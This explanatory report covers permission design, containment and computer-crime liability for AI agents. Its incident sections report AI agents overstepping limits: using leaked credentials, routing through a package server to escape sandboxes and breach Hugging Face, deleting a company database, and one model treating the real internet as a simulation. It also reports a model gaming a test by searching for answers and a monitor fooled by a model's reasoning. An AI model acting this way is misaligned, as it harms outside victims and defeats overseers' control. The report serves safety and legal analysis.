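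*T* is much harder to determine in practice than in this example. People use agents to avoid planning every step, so nobody knows in advance exactly which permissions the job will need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that this tempts developers to grant broad access at the start. The paper recommends limiting which tools the agent can see, which it can use at each step, what it can use them on, how much data they return, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. In the example, the developer could limit the agent to one named domain. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) similarly treats the tools an agent can see as authority it already holds, and proposes revealing risky tools only when a step needs them.

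An agent shouldn't choose its own limits. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that older security designs trusted a program to hold its own credentials and narrow them before passing them on. It argues that an AI agent shouldn't be trusted to do this, so the software that issues the credentials should decide what they allow.

### Credentials found by chance

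This assumes the agent uses only the credentials it was given. If the developer gives it the two-action token but leaves her own token in a file on the same machine, *C* is back to 12 actions. Something similar happened at PocketOS.

OpenAI's agents found credentials that belonged to strangers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the Hugging Face tokens were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and a login for another service was in an archive of text that people had shared online. These credentials would have worked no matter how carefully OpenAI had limited the ones it issued.

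The owner of a system can limit the damage by restricting what every credential can access, including those that nobody expects an agent to hold. In the Hugging Face attack, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took temporary credentials from one of Hugging Face's servers and could read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent took a broader token, which could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and used the secret to list about 54 further destinations.

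Short credential lifetimes help as well. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* notes that businesses can already buy systems that issue time-limited credentials on request. A token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time an agent found it in an old file or a public dataset. But long jobs fail when their token expires, unless the agent can get a new one. The issuing system also becomes a target. In July OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key for an internal server and could then issue themselves new administrator tokens at any time, so expiry dates would not have stopped them.

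### Permitted network destinations

A list of permitted destinations lets an agent connect only to the addresses on it. This works whatever credentials the agent has found, because an agent that can't reach Hugging Face can't use a Hugging Face token. An effective list would have kept all of Anthropic's test agents away from real companies. It would also have prevented a milder case that TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes, in which Kimi K3 used an unintended internet connection to search GitHub for the answers to a test.

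OpenAI blocked its agents from connecting directly to the internet, but they got around the restriction. They could install software from an internal package server that had internet access, and they exploited flaws in that server to make it send requests for them. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can reach shared services that have their own internet connections. Every service agents are allowed to reach therefore needs to be secure too.

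Lists also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Lists are poorly suited to some tasks, such as comparing prices at shops the user hasn't named. Other tasks require access to a site that an agent could also use to cause harm. Coding agents routinely download software from PyPI, so a list that would have stopped Mythos 5's harmful package has to allow downloading but block publishing. A list would probably not have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database, since an agent working on systems hosted by Railway has good reason to contact Railway.

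### Approval and approval fatigue

Another option is to make the agent ask a person before it does anything irreversible. If PocketOS's agent had needed permission to delete the volume, someone could have refused. But agents also ask about many harmless actions, and people stop reading the questions, a problem known as approval fatigue. Saltzer and Schroeder, who anticipated the general problem, wanted protections to be easy enough that people would routinely use them correctly.

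Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, from its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. It is more telling that 62% of users have at some point avoided prompts by either switching off permission checks or telling the agent not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

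Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

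Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding human review to auto mode would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Another 110 commands got past both checks. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people constantly, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

The testers may have been less careful than most developers, because they had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. But the decline during a session is harder to explain this way, because the same conditions applied throughout. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. That comparison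 is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Human approval can still be useful. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plans may have been poor, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention when they are asked only occasionally, and about something substantial. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Such a review would work best if the agent rarely asked about anything else. The service that holds the data can also ask for confirmation, which protects against careless people and faulty scripts as well as agents.

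### Delayed deletion and separate backups

A service with delayed deletion hides deleted data but keeps it for a set period, such as the 48 hours Railway now allows. With this delay, PocketOS could have undone its agent's command in minutes instead of losing a weekend. The service must pay to store data its customers no longer want, and customers who need data erased immediately for privacy reasons need another way to do it.

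The delay helps only if somebody notices the loss in time. The victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed its models' intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. If an agent had deleted data in one of these intrusions, a 48-hour delay could have expired long before anyone noticed.

A backup lasts longer, unless the command that deletes the original also deletes the backup, as happened to PocketOS's ordinary backups. The usual precaution is to keep the backup under separate credentials, so that no single token can delete both. Companies must then pay for extra storage and manage a second set of credentials, and restoring from a nightly backup can still lose a day's work.

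Neither measure protects confidential information, because a company that can restore a file an agent deleted still can't make outsiders forget one the agent published.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

Logs and identifiers can show a victim whose agent caused damage, though they don't prevent it. Hugging Face had extensive logs of the July attack, but the clues in them pointing to OpenAI were there only by accident.

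*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed identifiers that would show when an agent is acting and who is responsible for it, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already does something similar for web browsing by attaching a cryptographic signature to its requests, which lets a website check that they come from OpenAI's service. If every agent did this, the rival in the invented price comparison could at least have identified the company that runs the agent, and that company could have identified the shop owner.

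Signatures have drawbacks for users because they make it easier to track what someone's agent does and easier for a website to turn agents away, as Amazon wants to do. They also fail when an agent leaves its normal route. OpenAI's test agents sent some of their traffic through a Modal customer's application, where any identifier would have pointed to the wrong party. An operator who runs an agent on a home computer, as MJ Rathbun's did, can also leave the identifier out unless the sites where the agent posts require one.

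A simpler step within an organisation is to give each agent its own account. If an agent uses its user's token, the logs record its actions as the user's, which makes it hard to tell later who did what. Separate records could also matter in court if the organisation has to show that it took reasonable care.

### Rules taught to the model

Technical limits can't distinguish a deletion the user wants from one she doesn't, so developers also try to teach their models which actions fall outside a task. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, has included rules for agents since September 2025. Under these rules, an agent should stay within a scope the user has agreed to and keep side effects small, especially those that are hard to reverse.

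Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. It also tells Claude to report that it can't do a task rather than get round a safeguard, and to be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real. Mythos 5 did almost exactly the opposite when it decided that the real PyPI was a simulation. Both companies had published their rules before the incidents of summer 2026, which shows how far a model's behaviour can depart from what its developer has written.

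How well a model follows such rules depends largely on what its training rewards. OpenAI says it is making more use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building training exercises in which the model must stay within its task and permissions after it finds exposed credentials or encounters persuasive agents.

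An experiment by Anthropic supports this approach. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved to the same degree. This is better evidence of cause than the trends in OpenAI's training records, because Anthropic could compare the model before and after. It doesn't show how much cheating produces the effect, since no developer would normally train on such a concentrated mixture.

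Researchers have also tried to teach agents least privilege directly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests a standing instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry a tool at the same level before moving to a stronger one. It also proposes training agents to tolerate temporary failures and to use greater privileges only as a last resort.

### Penalising impact

An older idea was to make side effects costly to the agent without listing them in advance. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed penalising any action that changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. In a common version of the formula, the agent receives this adjusted reward:

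R′(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,no action)|

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is the action the agent is considering, and *R(s,a)* is the ordinary reward for that action. The designer picks *n* auxiliary goals unrelated to the task. *Qᵢ(s,a)* is the total future reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as it could. *Qᵢ(s,no action)* is the same quantity if it first did nothing. The vertical bars give the size of each difference regardless of sign, Σ adds these up over all *n* goals, and dividing by *n* gives the average. The designer sets *λ* to control how heavily the penalty counts.

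Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 10 by deleting a disk to clear an error, or 0 by doing nothing. There are two auxiliary goals, keeping a booking site running and producing a sales report. If the agent does nothing, it could expect 8 on the first and 6 on the second. If it deletes the disk, it could expect only 1 and 0. The differences of 7 and 6 average 6.5, and the penalty is *λ* times that average. With *λ* = 1, deletion is worth 10 − 6.5 = 3.5, so the agent deletes the disk. With *λ* = 2, deletion is worth 10 − 13 = −3, so the agent does nothing.

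The formula counts gains as well as losses. If the agent took an administrator role that raised its prospects on the two goals from 8 and 6 to 14 and 12, the average difference would be 6, almost the same as for the deletion. The formula therefore discourages an agent from breaking things and from collecting credentials it doesn't need.

The method worked in small simulated worlds, even with random auxiliary goals. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied it to SafeLife, a more complicated game in which patterns of cells grow and change. Using a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

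None of the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced after July 2026 uses this formula, probably for three reasons. First, an agent on the open internet would have to estimate how each command affects its prospects on unrelated goals, which is much harder than in a game. Second, the right value of *λ* is unclear, because people often ask agents to make large changes. Third, the penalty measures the agent's own abilities, which are only a rough proxy for harm to other people. For example, publishing an attack on Scott Shambaugh would hardly have changed what the agent could do next.

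Work on permissions still uses a narrower version of the idea. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) defines an envelope of authority sufficient for each task and penalises the model only for what it uses beyond that. This is close to penalising the use of *E* in the earlier example. Use beyond the envelope is easier to measure than attainable utility because the system can record which permissions an agent used, but somebody must define the envelope for every training task.

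### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI first addressed the weaknesses its agents had used. It stopped the ExploitGym tests, removed the package server from the research environment where they ran, and at first blocked all outgoing connections from that environment. It then began limiting connections across its research systems to approved destinations. High-risk work now has two independent layers of network control, so breaching one isn't enough to get out. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it isn't using them.

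It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When the system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The agents took nearly 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to several clusters, so a pause 30 minutes after an alert could have prevented most of the intrusion.

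By November OpenAI had a central system for stopping its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. That is quick enough to interrupt an attack that lasts for days, but the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds, so fast shutdown can't replace limits on what a single command can do.

OpenAI's network limits failed again within two months of the new measures, but this time its own new monitoring detected the failure. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which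 argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI now trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to escape from their test environments.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and the keys for accessing the model should stay outside them. Testers should check the isolation before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should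 also confirm that each task can be solved, so that agents don't look for other targets.

The prompt should list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries, and phrase the boundaries as instructions. If someone has left the connection open, "You should not access the internet" is still a valid rule, but "You do not have internet access", roughly what Anthropic had told its models, is false. A model may then mistake the real internet for a simulation.

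Anthropic later tested how some of its safeguards would have handled the three incidents it reported in July. Its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably, and the auto mode checks would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's own reasoning that everything was simulated. A block on outgoing connections doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

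Anthropic's newer models still overstep. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. Before misbehaving, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how often they would misbehave on the real internet.

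## Computer-crime law and the question of intent

The main US law against breaking into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Prosecutors use it against intruders, and victims can sue under it. It seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face well, since the agents used other people's credentials, ran commands on the company's servers and copied private data. But the relevant offences require a person who meant to get into the computer or damage it. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

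### The elements of the federal offences

Four CFAA offences could apply when an agent gets into or damages an outside system. All four concern a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. The statute defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so deleting a file or taking a website offline counts. Loss is broader and includes a victim's reasonable costs of investigation and repair, as well as revenue lost while a service is down.

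| Provision | What the defendant did | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded authorised access, and obtained information | Intentional | No damage needed |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sent a program, code or command that caused damage | No access needed, but the sending must be knowing | Intentional |
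| (a)(5)(B) | Accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage and loss | Intentional | None required |

Lawyers discussing AI agents have paid most attention to (a)(5)(B), because recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, is easier to prove than intent. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A hacker who breaks into a hospital's network to look around, knowing that his tools might crash it, is guilty under (a)(5)(B) if it crashes, because he meant to get in. An engineer who takes a huge risk with a program that then breaks into the network on its own has not intentionally accessed it. Prosecutors could not rely on (a)(5)(C) against her either, because it requires no fault for the damage but still requires intentional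 access.

### Authorisation after Van Buren

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database that his job allowed him to search. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that, under the decision, a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files or folders. Using permitted information for an improper purpose is not enough. The court compared the question of whether a person has access to whether a gate is up or down.

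An agent can therefore be far outside its task and still be within its authorisation under the CFAA. In Kanchi's example, the agent that cancels somebody else's job does so through an account that can cancel any job, so its access is authorised. Similarly, the token used in the PocketOS deletion belonged to PocketOS and gave full control of the company's account at Railway, which makes it hard to argue that anyone entered Railway's systems without authorisation. The remaining provision, (a)(5)(A), would require that somebody intended the damage, and nobody at PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic is known to have wanted the database deleted.

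A password found online lets its finder into the system, but the system's owner gave it to someone else, and leaving a password exposed is hardly an invitation to use it. The Hugging Face attack is an easy case on the element of authorization, since the agents used exposed credentials.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that automated copying of data from public web pages, which have no access barrier, is not access without authorisation. Ropes & Gray note that hiQ, which did the copying, still lost in the end. The lower court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case closed with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction ordering hiQ to stop.

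*Van Buren* left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether a site's written rules can too. The answer matters a great deal to website owners who want to keep agents out.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's case against Perplexity is about an agent that has the user's consent but not the website's. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label its traffic so that Amazon could recognise and block the assistant, and Amazon sued in November 2025. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the district judge, Maxine Chesney, found it a close question but thought Amazon was likely to win.

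Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to an article on Mondaq, the case established that a site can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their login details with that company, and that continued access after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised. If the same rule applied to Perplexity, its customers' consent would not have mattered.

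The Ninth Circuit avoided that result in August by deciding that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the technical facts behind the ruling. The Comet browser runs on the customer's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots of what the browser shows to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person and concluded that this person was the customer, who had used the assistant as a tool.

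In *Power Ventures*, the same court had mostly assumed that the company itself was accessing Facebook. The judges also drew on a case in which a court had not treated a browser extension's collection of data already sent to the user's computer as access. Perplexity's assistant does much more than that extension, but its maker's servers also have no direct contact with the website.

The judges also feared that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose customers to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser, and under the rule of lenity, courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Their concern is reasonable, but naming the customer as the person who accesses the site doesn't remove the risk. In comments added to McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users.

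At the hearing in June, one of the judges, John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" He also said the law was "not really built" to consider AI, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. The ruling did not answer his question, because if the company had not accessed a computer, the court did not need to decide whether the access was intentional.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. A software industry association supported the request in a brief, summarised in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The association argued that the judges had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant and left "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent. On 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place, MediaPost reported.

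The August ruling is the latest, but the lawsuit continues. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling depended heavily on how Perplexity's product works, so it could lose much of its force if the judges had the facts wrong. Amazon had meanwhile blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, with a pop-up message saying that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use.

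The ruling gives OpenAI little help with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents ran on its own systems and reached Hugging Face directly, not through a customer's browser. OpenAI had also built the agents and set their task, so there was no separate user to name as the person who accessed the servers. Ropes & Gray expect that a court may rule differently when an agent contacts outside servers directly. The law firm ZwillGen reads the ruling as suggesting that developers are not automatically responsible for what their agents do. On that reading, developers could still be held responsible when they also run the agents.

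### Whether anyone intended the intrusion

If OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers through its agents, a claimant or prosecutor would still have to show that it did so intentionally. The best precedent for them is *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. It spread much faster than he had planned and brought many of the computers to a halt. He argued that he had not meant to cause damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the law at the time required intent only for the unauthorised access.

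Morris's program broke into each computer without further instructions from him. Never having chosen a particular victim did not excuse him, and it presumably wouldn't excuse an AI company either. Cohen and colleagues pair his case with *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a car owner alleged that a remote software update had damaged the car's system. Porsche had not intended the damage, but the court found that the owner had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires. The court was deciding whether the claim could proceed, and did not find Porsche liable.

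OpenAI ran a hacking test with the models' safety filters off and with a connection to a package server that could reach the internet. Cohen and colleagues argue that such choices support a plausible claim of recklessness under (a)(5)(B). In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Michael Zweiback, a former head of the cybercrime section at the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, thinks prosecutors have statutes they could use against a company that was reckless in testing its agents. He thinks that if the harm were substantial, they would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

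However, this argument does not show that OpenAI intended the access. Morris wrote his program to get into computers he had no right to use, and Porsche sent its update to the cars it meant to update. Both intended the access and were surprised by the damage. OpenAI meant its agents to break into practice targets and told them to use no other way in, so it had not planned the access itself. The recklessness argument has the same weakness. Switching off the filters may well have been reckless, but recklessness matters under (a)(5)(B) only if somebody has intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

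A prosecutor could try to prove intent by arguing that OpenAI meant its agents to break into computers in general, and that it doesn't matter which ones. This argument is weak, because breaking into a practice target with its owner's permission isn't an offence. A better argument would start from what OpenAI knew when it restarted the tests on 7 July. Its staff had already seen agents reach the internet and had found that someone had taken administrator access to an internal service. The law sometimes treats a person as intending a result they know is practically certain. But before the restart, OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about, which suggests that the people responsible wrongly thought the agents would stay contained.

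Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say these companies were trying to break into other networks, and that an agent's intention would be hard to attribute to its company. In *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, Zick (2026) agrees that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face and suggests that carelessness may be a better ground for a claim.

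Companies answer for the intentions of their employees. If an OpenAI engineer had described using a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized" and then used it, that message would probably be the main evidence in the case. An agent wrote those words, however, and the law has no established rule for attributing an AI model's state of mind to the company that runs it. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's assistant as a tool makes such a rule harder to argue for. If an agent is only a tool, its operator may be the one who accesses the computer, but the tool has no intention to attribute to the operator.

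The public evidence therefore weighs against liability under the CFAA. That could change if evidence emerged that someone at OpenAI knew agents were getting into Hugging Face and let them continue. OpenAI says staff made the connection only on 20 July. But its agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in training runs in May, so it matters a great deal when the company learned of that and who was told. Anthropic's position is safer because it says it believed its test machines had no internet connection.

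### The Justice Department and the FBI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. It directs the Attorney General to give priority to CFAA cases in which somebody used AI to break into a computer or damage it. Among them are cases where a person has AI agents obtain data unlawfully and then uses that data for a crime.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. They probably overstate the order's effect. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to prioritize, but only Congress can change what they have to prove. The order's wording is also a better fit for people who deliberately use agents to break the law than for companies that lose control of a test.

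Cohen and colleagues also advise companies to document each decision to switch off a safeguard, along with the risk assessment and containment measures they relied on. Such a record could help show that a company took the danger seriously, but it could also help the other side prove recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk.

The FBI has taken a narrow view so far. In September its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who created models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic on the known facts. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the Justice Department did not plan to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law. When Tucker wrote on 24 September, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation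 of the incidents.

### Suing under the federal statute

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation and an injunction, whether or not a prosecutor brings charges. The victim must usually show at least $5,000 of loss within one year. If that is the only qualifying harm, the victim can recover only economic losses. The victim must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

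Hugging Face would easily meet the $5,000 threshold, because its repairs and outside forensic work must have cost far more. The rental firms in the PocketOS case might also meet it, but they would first have to identify a violation, and a deletion through PocketOS's own token probably isn't one.

A civil claim is easier to prove than a criminal charge because the claimant needs only to show that the facts are more likely true than not. But the claimant must still prove a violation of the statute, including the same state of mind that a criminal charge requires, so showing that a company was careless is not enough.

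Section 1030(g) also rules out claims for negligent design or manufacture of hardware or software. If Hugging Face complained that OpenAI had trained a model prone to breaking in, or had built a poorly contained test environment, OpenAI could reply that this is a complaint about software design. Hugging Face could answer that it objects to how OpenAI operated the agents in July, with filters and monitoring switched off. The exclusion applies only to CFAA claims, so it would not stop a negligence claim under state law.

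### California's hacking law and the autonomy defence

California's computer-crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code (the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act), is broader than the CFAA in several ways. One provision covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer. The statute's definition of access includes causing input to a computer's memory or processing functions. The owner of the computer or data can sue for compensation without showing $5,000 of loss, and has three years to do so.

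In the Amazon case, the Ninth Circuit held that the question under California's section 502 was which person had accessed the computer or caused the access, and Amazon's claim under that section failed along with its federal one. State courts don't have to follow that reading, so a claimant could still argue there that the words "causes to be accessed" cover a developer whose agent did the accessing. The claimant would also have to prove that the defendant acted knowingly.

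Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which AB 316 created, does not solve this problem. It bars the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but knowledge is part of the case that the claimant must make out before any defence is needed.

The provision would stop OpenAI from arguing that it isn't responsible because the agents attacked Hugging Face by themselves. OpenAI could still argue that none of its staff knew the agents were there. A court may have trouble separating these two arguments because they rest on much the same facts. But barring both would in effect turn every offence that requires knowledge into a strict liability offence whenever AI was involved. The provision's wording doesn't go that far, and it expressly allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability.

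The provision should matter more for claims that don't depend on what the defendant knew. For example, if a claimant shows that a company failed to take reasonable care, the company can no longer argue that the agent's independent decision broke the link between that failure and the harm.

### The LASST lawsuit

On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. The suit may be the first test of these arguments, although the agents never attacked LASST itself. CNBC reported that the case appeared to be the first public one seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its own rogue systems, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

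LASST claims that OpenAI broke section 502 by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing access to them, taking or using data without permission, and introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for harmful code such as viruses (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). In its complaint, LASST also cites section 1714.46 and argues that OpenAI is responsible as both the developer and the deployer of the agents.

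Section 502 gives the right to sue to the owner of the affected computers or data, and LASST owns neither. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge business practices that are unfair or unlawful under another statute. A claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack, and that it has held three briefings.

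There is some legal support for suing on this basis. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can sue if it spends staff time responding to an unfair practice that threatens its existing mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. OpenAI could argue that warning people about dangerous technology is LASST's ordinary work, so the attack diverted nothing. LASST's kind of injury also fits poorly with section 1714.46, which applies where AI has allegedly harmed the claimant, since LASST lost time only because it chose to respond to the agents.

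The complaint alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The first allegation depends on attributing an agent's state of mind to its company, which no court has yet done. The second is more conventional, but requires evidence of what the employees or officers knew or deliberately avoided confirming.

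LASST has some evidence of that kind. It alleges that agents were reaching the internet through OpenAI's package server by 26 May and had taken administrator control of it by 26 June. It also alleges that OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the claim as being that OpenAI failed to rein in hundreds of agents it knew were running amok. Proving this would show that OpenAI knew its agents were escaping, but LASST would still have to show that someone knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that they were getting into other people's computers. Staff who investigated the July outage and tried to fix its causes don't look wilfully blind, although leaving the monitoring off is harder to explain.

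The unfairness claim may be more promising, because a business practice can be unfair without breaking section 502. LASST argues that OpenAI unfairly leaves others to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions. A court could accept this argument without finding that anyone at OpenAI knew about the intrusion as it happened.

LASST is seeking attorneys' fees and an injunction, so no one would be compensated if it won. Part of the injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. OpenAI maintains that it never did so knowingly, so it could accept that part without changing anything. LASST also asks the court to stop unfair practices more generally. Such an order could affect how OpenAI runs its tests, but a judge would have to specify what it requires.

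OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". Reports up to 3 October describe only the complaint and this public reply, so no judge had yet assessed the claims.

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. He mentioned "structural reasons" for this but did not explain them in the reported remarks. Hugging Face has not explained its position in these reports. It may still sue, since the time limit runs until July 2028 under federal law and July 2029 under Californian law.

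### The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act

British law poses a similar difficulty over what the defendant knew. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing at the time that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, which weakens a company's argument that it was aiming at a different target. But a company that believes its agents are attacking only practice systems doesn't know that their access is unauthorised.

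Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer or its data. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but here too the person must know that the act is unauthorised. A British prosecutor who could prove only that a company took foolish risks would therefore fail for nearly the same reason as an American one. The Act creates only criminal offences, so a victim who wants compensation must sue on another ground.

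### The price-comparison example

In the invented example, the shop owner's agent first reads the rival's public price pages. After *hiQ*, this is very unlikely to count as access without authorisation, even if the rival's terms prohibit automated visitors. The rival might have a contract claim if the shop owner agreed to those terms.

The login with a found password, by contrast, meets every element of a claim except intentional access by a person. The rival never gave that password to the shop owner or her agent, the price file is information, and the $60,000 loss is well above the $5,000 threshold. The three-hour outage is damage because it made the site unavailable.

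If the agent runs in the shop owner's browser, as Perplexity's does, she is probably the person who accessed the site. But she asked only for prices and did not know about the login, so she did not intend to enter the part of the site behind it. If the agent runs on its provider's servers and contacts the rival's site directly, the provider is more likely to be the one who accessed it, but it would not have known about this login either. The developer of the underlying model is even further removed from the access, unless it is also the provider.

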